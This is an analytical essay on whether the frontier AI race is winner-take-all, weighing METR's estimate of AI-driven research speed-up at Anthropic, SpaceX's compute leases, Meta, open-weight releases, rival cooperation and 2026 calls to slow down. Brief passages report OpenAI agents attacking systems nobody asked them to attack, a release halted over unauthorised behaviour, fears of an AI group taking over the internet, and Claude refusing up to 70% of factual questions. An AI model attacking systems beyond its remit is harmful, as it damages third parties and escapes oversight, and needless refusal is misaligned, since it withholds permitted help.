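All the evidence so far comes from a period when people did most AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up that research. Its staff interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

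METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up came from using AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

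The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate from the index also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR noted that the index measures easily checked tasks and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the speed-up look larger than it is.

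Whether a faster pace lengthens a lead depends on whether rivals speed up too. Suppose the leader starts four months ahead, measured in months of work at the old pace. If only the leader doubles its speed, it will be 16 months ahead after a year. If both labs double their speed, the leader will still be four months of work ahead, but the follower will cover that distance in two months. A speed-up that reaches every lab would therefore make leads shorter in time.

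METR got a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. That might seem to show Anthropic pulling away, but METR offered two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. OpenAI says it is making good progress towards an AI researcher of its own, which it hopes to have by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

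#### How much a better AI researcher helps

A lab with much better AI may not do research much faster. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute is growing no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

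Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so if compute stays the same, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work done, and tripling it takes nine times as much work. She also allows for the easiest discoveries running out, and guesses that Anthropic's researchers must now be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Staff told METR in informal polls that the figure was about 12, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

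The same square root limits how quickly followers fall behind. Suppose the leader's AI makes its researchers ten times as fast and the follower's only five times. The leader then discovers methods about 3.2 times as fast as before AI, and the follower about 2.2 times. Once training compute is included, the follower progresses at 78% of the leader's speed, so it falls less than three months further behind each year. It could match the leader's speed with twice as much compute for experiments, which a company such as Google might be able to afford.

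#### What would make a lead permanent

A short lead would become permanent only if the speed-up kept growing. METR saw no clear obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident and had changed its mind several times as it received more information. Cotra points out that discoveries get harder to find, so AI has to become more and more helpful just to sustain the new pace. If it does, and the leader always has the best AI, the leader could pull away. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that obstacles could appear.

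For second place to be worthless, the follower would also have to be unable to copy what the leader had learned. Anthropic seems to think others could copy it. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had cut so much from METR's report partly because the details were commercially sensitive and partly because they could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His explanation suggests that Anthropic doesn't yet think its lead is safe, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic thinks second place is worthless, because ordinary companies guard their methods too.

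Outsiders might not notice a lead growing. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be consistent with a one-time jump and no lasting change in the pace of improvement. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Epoch's rankings and the OECD's frontier cover models that people can use, so two labs could appear tied while one had a much better unreleased model.

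Finally, as in Bostrom's argument, the leader would have to use its lead to shut its rivals out for good. A lab that was a year ahead but couldn't get enough chips to serve its customers would still leave plenty of business for the runner-up.

OpenAI's investors don't seem to have thought any of this had happened. On 6 November 2026, the day after METR published its estimate, OpenAI received $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had wanted $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), but some investors had also cut their estimates for Anthropic's listing, from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The investors had presumably agreed their terms before reading METR's report, but OpenAI's total later reached $15 billion at the same valuation, so some of them apparently still thought the company was worth that much. They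 may have doubted METR's estimate, or expected OpenAI's own models to speed up its research just as much.

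## How trailing companies behave

A trailing company can follow the leaders at a steady pace, spend heavily to catch up, gamble on an unusual approach, or stop. Suppose the steady plan gives it a 5% chance of finishing first, an 80% chance of finishing second and a 15% chance of ending up with nothing. A gamble on a radically new design gives it a 10% chance of first, a 10% chance of second and an 80% chance of nothing. If first place is worth $1,000 billion and second place is worthless, the steady plan has an expected value of $50 billion and the gamble $100 billion. If second place is worth $400 billion (s = 0.4), the steady plan has an expected value of $370 billion and the gamble only $140 billion. The gamble is better only if s is below about 0.07.

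A lab that thinks second place is nearly worthless should gamble, spend whatever would make it a contender, or quit, while one that thinks second place is valuable should settle into a profitable position behind the leader. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, has done some of all these things.

### SpaceX rents its computers to rivals

xAI first tried to catch up by building faster than anyone else. It put up its first big data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, in about four months in 2024. Musk wrote that being faster than other AI companies was "the only way to catch up", according to Semafor's *Elon Musk is winning the AI race*. Speed was expensive. In 2025, xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google*.

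On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from Musk's company SpaceX. Three months earlier, Musk had publicly called Anthropic evil. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports from SpaceX's listing documents that the rent was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total. Anthropic was also getting part of the newer Colossus 2. But after the first three months, either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could count on only about six months of rent, or at most $7.5 billion.

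Google signed a similar lease in June, agreeing to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips from October 2026 to June 2029, again cancellable on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Google called this a short-term way to meet demand for its AI services. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that Google owned roughly 5% of SpaceX. Google therefore also stood to gain from anything that made SpaceX look more valuable before its listing that month.

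Anthropic kept adding computing capacity. By November, it expected to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December, and up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). The total could be lower because either side can give notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

Renting out compute quickly became SpaceX's largest source of income. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) reports that the company's AI division had revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter, mostly from these rentals. One customer supplied about $5 billion, or 34.5% of the whole company's revenue. Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, according to Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*.

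### Why the chips were idle

SpaceX originally planned to train its Grok models at three sites at once. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that Colossus 1 was more than ten miles from the other two and that its ageing network caused delays, according to a summary in 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026). Colossus 1 also had a mix of Nvidia chip generations, while the newer sites were more uniform.

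Both problems are serious in training because the chips have to keep exchanging results. If one site takes three seconds over its part of a step and another takes two, the faster site waits a third of the time. The problems matter much less for answering customers' questions, since a few chips in one building can handle each answer. Anthropic wanted the capacity mainly to serve customers, and it relaxed Claude's usage limits as soon as it had the deal. Colossus 1 was therefore worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX, whatever either company thought about second place.

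SpaceX also had too few customers of its own. Downloads of the Grok app fell from more than 20 million in January 2026 to about 8.3 million in April, according to Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, although a controversy over sexualised images had inflated the January figure. The Information reported that xAI was using only 11% of its chips' theoretical computing capacity, compared with about 40% at rival labs. Even busy chips fall well short of their theoretical maximum, so the figure doesn't mean that 89% of the chips were switched off. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* says it was unclear how much of the shortfall came from weak demand.

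Idle chips explain the first lease better than the later ones. Musk said he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because training had already moved to Colossus 2 (Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). But Anthropic then also leased some of Colossus 2, and SpaceX is now building new data centres partly to rent them out.

### The bet behind the lease

The May contract was worth $15 billion a year before costs. Running Colossus 1 costs little by comparison, since SpaceX had already bought the chips. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, estimates that electricity is at most about 1% of the rent.

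If first place is worth $1 trillion more than second, the lease is worthwhile for SpaceX only if each year of it lowers the company's chance of finishing first by less than 1.5 percentage points. If the gap is $3 trillion, the limit is 0.5 points. Assuming first place is worth $3 trillion, second place is worth two-thirds as much in the first case (s = 2/3) and nothing in the second (s = 0).

Nobody outside the companies knows how much the lease changes SpaceX's chances, but a company with little chance of winning has little to lose. Suppose Anthropic has a 40% chance of finishing first, a year of the lease raises this to 43%, and the three points come from its rivals in proportion to their own chances. Suppose also that every place below first is worth the same as second. The lease then costs SpaceX:

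| SpaceX's chance before the lease | Percentage points lost | Cost if the gap is $1,000bn | Cost if the gap is $3,000bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | $2.5bn | $7.5bn |
| 10% | 0.5 | $5bn | $15bn |
| 30% | 1.5 | $15bn | $45bn |

A company with a 5% chance should accept $15 billion a year in either case. A company with a 30% chance would break even by accepting at the smaller gap and lose $30 billion a year at the larger one. So SpaceX may have accepted because second place pays. Or it may have more or less dropped out of a race in which only first place pays, as Harris and Vickers's model predicts for a company far enough behind, in which case it might as well rent its equipment to the leader.

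SpaceX would probably have slowed Anthropic down, at least for a while, by refusing to rent it chips. Anthropic was so short of compute that it was rationing paying customers' usage, and new data centres usually take years to build. SpaceX might argue that Anthropic would have rented chips from someone else anyway, but that seems only partly true.

Musk had other reasons to agree. Axios points out that renting out the chips let SpaceX avoid writing off billions of dollars in unused capacity just before it went public. Musk was also fighting OpenAI in court, and a stronger Anthropic is bad for OpenAI. If he would mind an OpenAI victory much more than an Anthropic one, the lease could appeal to him at any value of s. He said in May that he had met senior people at Anthropic and been impressed, and that SpaceX could take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity.

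### Renting against developing

Musk has been blunter with his staff. In August 2026, he temporarily renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", The New York Times reported in November. He may have meant the name to shame the engineers into working harder, so it is not a reliable statement of strategy. He also told them that revenue per chip mattered more than test scores, according to International Business Times UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. Michael Nicolls, the head of the AI division, told staff in November that they were falling behind Anthropic.

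In public, Musk mostly talks about how profitable it is to rent out data centres. He said in early November that SpaceX was getting $50 billion a year from investments of $35 billion, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX's Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it*. At that rate, a data centre would pay for itself in a little over eight months, before running costs. Alderson estimated in June, based on the first two leases, that it would take about 18 months. Even then, a company that badly wanted to win would have reason to rent out data centres, since the profits could buy more chips for its own research.

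The 90-day exit clause suggests that SpaceX hasn't entirely given up on developing AI. A company that had would probably prefer a guaranteed customer, and most of Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft can't be cancelled. Musk said he wanted to be able to reclaim the capacity if SpaceX's own needs grew, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. But the clause would also be useful to a company that only wanted to rent out compute. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX could threaten to end the contract and then charge two or three times as much. Musk replied that the clause worked both ways, since prices would fall if compute became plentiful.

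SpaceX is still developing Grok. It released Grok 4.5 in July, and Musk told investors in August that Grok 5 should be out by the end of the year, according to the call transcript published by SpaceX (2026). It also bought Cursor, which makes a popular AI tool for programmers, after securing the right to do so for $60 billion. But it dropped its AI companions, disbanded the 60-person team behind its image generator and moved other engineers to work on Grok's core abilities. It seems that SpaceX still wants a competitive model but no longer has the resources to do everything.

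SpaceX's largest investments, however, depend more on demand for compute than on Grok. SpaceX expects to add about 10 gigawatts of data centres in 2027, which would cost $300–500 billion at the rate of roughly $30–50 billion per gigawatt given in Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*. On 18 November, Musk said Anthropic had told him it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*. Anthropic has not announced any such order. If it does, more of SpaceX's money will depend on a rival's success than on the success of its own model.

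SpaceX's plan to put AI computers into orbit from 2027 is the closest to a gamble of the strategies here. SpaceX could gain a supply of compute that no other lab can match, or lose the money it spends on the plan. But a rocket company would be interested in orbital data centres even if it didn't believe AI was a winner-take-all race.

The simplest explanation is that Musk thinks SpaceX has a small chance of winning, doesn't want to give up that chance, and has found tenants who will pay extraordinary rents in the meantime. This explanation is consistent with almost any value of s. Cory Johnson, a market strategist, told Michigan Public (*SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth*, 2026) that SpaceX had spare capacity because Grok hadn't impressed, and that renting it out was the weaker business in the long run.

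### Meta spends to catch up

Meta responded to falling behind by spending more on its own AI. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. Two months later, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new superintelligence lab. Meta's recruiting campaign followed. In January 2026, the company told investors to expect capital spending of $115–135 billion that year, up from $72 billion in 2025.

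This is what we would expect from a company that thinks second place is worthless and still hopes to be first. At the rent Google pays under its SpaceX lease, 110,000 chips bring in about $11 billion a year, so Meta gives up roughly that much by keeping the same number for itself. If first place is worth $1 trillion more than second, keeping those chips makes sense only if they raise Meta's chance of winning by at least 1.1 percentage points a year or are useful in some other way.

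Meta's chips are probably worth more to it than the rent it gives up by keeping them. Meta's annual revenue is about $200 billion, almost all of it from advertising. If better AI raised that by 5%, Meta would gain $10 billion a year, which nearly covers the lost rent even if Meta never catches up with its rivals. Meta also pays Anthropic a great deal for Claude, so a decent model of its own could save it money. In October 2026, Zuckerberg said a shortage of compute was the only thing limiting Muse, Meta's AI assistant, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches 'Financeable' Chips*. Executives who want more data centres often say this, but if he is right, Meta has enough customers to use its chips, which SpaceX did not.

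Meta and SpaceX were both behind in 2026, but Meta was hoarding compute while SpaceX was renting it out. Meta can show a mediocre assistant to billions of users, whereas SpaceX's Grok never had enough users to fill the Colossus 1 data center. The difference may therefore have nothing to do with the companies' beliefs about second place.

### Microsoft sells everyone's models

Microsoft has come closest to settling into a profitable place behind the leaders. It sells computing to OpenAI and Anthropic, owns shares in both, and since September 2025 has offered Claude alongside OpenAI's models in Copilot, its assistant for office workers. If either lab wins, Microsoft earns money from selling it computing, from its share of the lab's profits and from selling the lab's models to its own customers. Microsoft would therefore still do well even if second place were worth very little for its own models.

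But Microsoft is also developing its own models, even though Mustafa Suleyman has argued for staying a few months behind. One reason could be to bargain with its suppliers, which only requires a model good enough to make a threat to switch believable. In an invented example, Microsoft pays $10 billion a year for other companies' models and spends $3 billion a year on a slightly worse one of its own. If the threat gets it a 40% discount, it saves $4 billion a year, more than its own model costs, even if no customer ever uses that model.

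Microsoft was patient partly because its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing human-level AI independently until October 2025. It announced its superintelligence team within weeks of the restriction ending. Following made sense while Microsoft wasn't allowed to lead, so its earlier conduct is weaker evidence about s than it seems.

### Giving models away

Most of the leading Chinese developers, and Meta until recently, have released open-weight models. Giving away a model can be good business for a follower, even though models are very expensive to make. Suppose Alibaba could earn $300 million a year by charging for a model. If it gives the model away instead, and customers spend an extra $2 billion a year running it on Alibaba's cloud at a 20% profit margin, Alibaba earns $400 million. Zuckerberg made a similar argument in a 2024 open letter. He wrote that because Meta didn't make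 its money by selling access to models, releasing them cost it much less than it would cost a company that did.

DeepSeek and Moonshot have no large cloud business, so they need other reasons to release their models openly. Export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, and a lab that can't serve many customers itself loses less by letting other companies run its models. Businesses abroad may also be unwilling to send their data to a Chinese company but willing to run a Chinese model on their own machines. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection when technology is changing so fast, and that his company's real advantage was its team.

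If Liang meant what he said, he didn't share the main assumption behind a very low s, which is that a technical lead can shut others out. A lab that expected the next breakthrough to decide everything would be foolish to publish a model close to its best, because rivals could study it and build on it. But a lab with no hope of winning loses nothing by publishing, so open release is ambiguous in the same way as SpaceX's lease.

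Labs' behavior as they catch up is more informative. In 2025, Alibaba kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed while releasing the weights of smaller ones. That July, while Meta was spending heavily to catch up, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. In August, OpenAI released two open-weight models, both weaker than its best. Labs at every rank seem to tend to give away the models they can't charge much for and keep the more profitable ones closed, much as companies in many other industries give away samples and basic versions. This suggests that the labs care about profits in today's market, but it is weak evidence of what they expect from recursive self-improvement.

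### Start-ups that gave up

Three well-funded American start-ups stopped trying to build frontier models in 2024. Inflection was the first, in March, when Microsoft hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of his colleagues. Amazon hired the founders of Adept in June, and Google rehired the founders of Character.AI in August. Adept said that continuing to train its own large models would have meant spending much of its time raising money. Character.AI said it would rely more on models that other companies had built. Semafor reported that October that most independent competitors to OpenAI had folded because of the billion-dollar costs and the uncertainty.

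The winner-take-all picture predicts exits like these, but most of the start-ups were so far behind that they should have quit whatever second place was worth. Suppose a start-up has a 0.1% chance of finishing first and the same chance of finishing second, and its next model will cost $2 billion. If first place is worth $1,000 billion, the start-up's prospects are worth $1 billion when second place is worth nothing (s = 0) and $1.4 billion when second place is worth 40% as much as first (s = 0.4). Both figures are below the cost of the model, so it should quit in either case.

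Inflection's exit is better evidence for a low s than the other two because the company was close to the leader, though it applies to a start-up with no cloud service, office software or advertising business through which to sell a model. Less than two weeks before the Microsoft deal, Inflection released a model that it said came near to GPT-4, then still among the best in the world, with 40% of the training compute. Its chatbot had about a million daily users. If being slightly behind the leader had been worth much on its own, Inflection should have been able to raise the money to continue. Its investors and founders evidently preferred to exit, perhaps because it had a good model but no obvious way to make money from it.

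Stopping didn't necessarily mean failing, either. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its technology.

New companies have kept entering the race since 2024, even though training has become much more expensive. Reflection AI, for example, raised $2 billion in 2025 to build open-weight frontier models and now rents compute from SpaceX, as do Anthropic and Google. The rental market makes it easier to enter late, because a start-up no longer has to build a data centre first. It also makes it easier to quit, because a company can rent out the compute it no longer needs, as SpaceX has done.

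### Whether the leaders specialise

Second place would be worth more if the two leading labs were first in different markets, because neither would have to overtake the other to do well. Suppose the industry earns $60 billion a year in profit from consumers and $40 billion from businesses, and the leader in each market takes 80% while the other lab takes the rest. If one lab leads in both, it makes $80 billion and its rival makes $20 billion, so s, the second lab's profit divided by the first's, is 0.25. If OpenAI leads among consumers and Anthropic among businesses, OpenAI makes $56 billion and Anthropic $44 billion, and s rises to 0.79.

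This picture is partly true. OpenAI has by far the most popular chatbot, and Anthropic grew mainly by selling to businesses and programmers. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was a key reason for its rapid growth in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Anthropic said the average developer using the tool spent at least 20 hours a week with it.

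But the two labs compete in each other's markets. OpenAI also sells heavily to businesses, and in September, Ramp's customers were spending more on its GPT-6 Astra than on Claude Fable. Anthropic used the extra capacity from Colossus 1 partly to raise the limits for individual subscribers. If the labs had settled on separate markets, we would expect each to stay out of the other's, at least while compute was scarce.

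Trailing companies don't seem to be looking for empty niches either. SpaceX closed its companions project, shrank its work on images and bought a programming tool. Companions and images were the parts of Grok that least resembled Claude. Musk told investors that training Grok 5 on SpaceX's own data would make it by far the best model at engineering. Programming is a large market, so an ordinary company might reasonably enter it too. But it is also the skill AI most needs to do AI research, so a lab racing towards recursive self-improvement would want to be best at it even if programmers paid nothing.

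## Cooperation, conflict and restraint between rivals

Google and Amazon both train their own models, yet they have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sell it compute. A company in a winner-take-all race should be reluctant to help a rival this way, because it loses almost everything if the rival wins.

### Owning part of a rival

At the November listing price, Google's 13.7% of Anthropic and Amazon's 14.7% were each worth roughly $200 billion. Amazon had already recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion from raising the value of its holdings after a funding round, according to Fortune (2026).

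The table shows how much its stake would soften a defeat for Google, if first place is worth $1,000 billion and Google and Anthropic take the top two places:

| Google's payoff | s = 0, no stake | s = 0, 13.7% stake | s = 0.4, no stake | s = 0.4, 13.7% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google first, Anthropic second | $1,000bn | $1,000bn | $1,000bn | $1,055bn |
| Anthropic first, Google second | $0 | $137bn | $400bn | $537bn |
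| Gap | $1,000bn | $863bn | $600bn | $518bn |

The stake shrinks the gap by 13.7% at any value of s. If second place is worthless and Anthropic wins, the stake gives Google $137 billion. Google would still be $863 billion better off winning, so it has almost as much reason to compete as it would without the stake. The stake protects Google only against losing to Anthropic. If OpenAI won a winner-take-all race, Google's shares in Anthropic would be worthless too.

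Neither Google nor Amazon can use its shares to make Anthropic slow down, because the shares carry no votes. They might still compete with it a little less fiercely, since Google's stake, for example, loses 13.7 cents for every dollar of profit Google takes from Anthropic. The US Justice Department wanted Google to sell its AI investments as part of a case about internet search, but dropped the demand in March 2025.

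### Selling compute to a rival

Anthropic has committed to pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion, under contracts that are among the largest in its draft prospectus. It also promised Microsoft $31 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. All three companies develop competing models, and together they were due to receive more than half of the roughly $450 billion in cloud commitments that the newspaper counted. Parameter, a less reliable source, puts Google's contract at $200 billion over five years.

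These sales could make sense for Google even if second place were worthless. Suppose first place is worth $1 trillion and the extra compute raises Anthropic's chance of winning by one percentage point. That point is worth $10 billion to Anthropic's shareholders, including $1.4 billion to Google. If a third of the point comes from Google's own chance of winning, Google also loses $3.3 billion, for a net loss of about $2 billion. At a 20% profit margin, the $111 billion contract would earn Google $22 billion, enough to offset an 11-point rise in Anthropic's chance. If first place were worth $10 trillion, the same profit would offset only about one point.

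The length of the contracts is better evidence. Most of Anthropic's commitments run for seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of them. If losing the race would make Anthropic worthless, its promise to pay in 2033 would be worth little unless it won. Google and Amazon apparently expect Anthropic to be able to pay whether or not it finishes first, or expect to find other customers if it can't. Compute was so scarce in 2026 that even Google was leasing chips from SpaceX, so other customers would probably have been easy to find.

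### Cooperation that costs little

Labs also cooperate when no money changes hands. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, such as calendars and databases. OpenAI and Google adopted it within six months. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

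A shared standard makes it easier for customers to switch. A company that has connected its databases to Claude can connect them to ChatGPT without starting again. This helps a lab that is behind and raises s a little. A leading lab that thought the market was winner-take-all might therefore prefer a private standard that kept customers from leaving. Anthropic was behind OpenAI when it published the protocol, but it continued to support the protocol after catching up.

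Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models and about dangerous capabilities. A lab can warn a rival about a way to trick models into helping with a biological attack, and can do so without revealing how to train a better model. Every lab benefits if the warning prevents an accident that would turn the public against AI, so we should expect this kind of cooperation at any value of s.

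OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's public models, after both had switched off some safeguards that would have interfered. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

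Each company let a competitor look for embarrassing faults in its models and publish what it found. That took some trust, but the tests covered only models that customers could already use, so neither company revealed much about its next one. Sharing unreleased models or training methods would have been far more surprising.

### Cut-offs, copying and lawsuits

While the companies were preparing those results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude. Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had accused OpenAI's technical staff of breaking Claude's terms of service by using its programming tools shortly before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and model comparisons.

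Two months earlier, Anthropic had sharply reduced direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a start-up that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Yet Anthropic sells a great deal of Claude to Meta, which has its own frontier models, and lets Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell Claude to their customers.

Anthropic has refused to supply its closest rival but supplies companies further behind. This fits a low s, because helping a close rival does Anthropic the most harm when second place is worthless. But an ordinary software company might do the same, because OpenAI was a small customer and a large competitor, whereas Amazon and Google bring Anthropic many customers who already use their clouds. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to see how Anthropic treats a close rival that is also an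 important customer. Meta could become one if its models catch up.

Many disputes concern distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It often costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

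Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had started sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation, which helps them defend their business against followers. If second place were worthless, a lab would worry mainly about its closest rival, and helping that rival keep its methods private could be a mistake. The cooperation looks more like that of a few companies that expect to share a market and want to keep cheap copies out. The labs also had political reasons to cooperate, because all three have warned about Chinese AI.

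In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to businesses with majority Chinese ownership. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a noticeable sum for a company that made $4.6 billion that year. But Anthropic gave national security as its main reason, so the decision may reflect its fear of a Chinese victory more than its view of what second place is worth to an American company.

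Trade-secret lawsuits between labs are poor evidence about s, because companies in many industries file them and a few million dollars in legal fees is a tiny cost to a lab. In September 2025, xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI employees to obtain secrets about the Grok models and xAI's data centres. A judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a revised one.

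### The calls to slow down

Restraint is a harder test than lawsuits or shared standards because a lab that slows down can lose its place. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to restrain it at all, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. But Anthropic publicly raised the idea of slowing or suspending development in June, and Altman said in July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

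In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The statement did not commit any of them to slowing down. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

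Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The other two proposals depended on other companies and governments, partly because American competition law might prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down.

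Altman promised to accept evaluators too, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis agreed with the direction but said the details still needed work. Agreeing required little of them, since nobody had yet proposed a specific limit.

Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz thought was clearly the best model available. This did not break any promise, because the essay had said that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders check, not halting training or technical progress. But the release shows how little the call changed at first, since a company could ask for slower progress across the industry and still take the lead.

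The main steps that followed fall into two groups, depending on whether a company acted alone or asked others to act too:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Did it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | No |
| 28 September | OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | No |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Each promises safety checks, but none promises to slow down |
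| 30 November | OpenAI proposes limits on capability | Yes |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model | No |

### Acting alone

OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. It later said it had also paused training and testing in September for safety and security work, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The pause and the halted release may have been part of the same decision.

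These actions cost OpenAI revenue from customers who would have paid for the new model. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to halt the release. Its agents had already broken into other organisations' computers, and another incident could have led to lawsuits and lost customers. So OpenAI might have halted the release even if it didn't care about a wider catastrophe. The delay was also short, and by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Anthropic's best model on Epoch AI's index.

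Anthropic delayed an earlier stage of development. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would put off pretraining its next model, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of text, from November to January. He said no particular incident had led to the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and said the delay would last longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety, which is about 2% of its workforce.

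The six-week delay went further than Anthropic's prospectus had suggested a month earlier. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay doesn't entirely contradict that, because it is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said would greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic could also use some of its computers for other work during the delay, such as improving its existing models or serving customers.

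Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. If investors had thought the delay reduced its chance of winning from 45% to 42%, and nothing else had changed, its shares should have fallen by about 7% at s = 0, or by about 3% at s = 0.4. Anthropic had been listed for only 11 days, and its price was moving so much that either fall would have been hard to see. But investors clearly weren't alarmed. Some may have thought that a safer company was worth more, or that the delay would make little difference.

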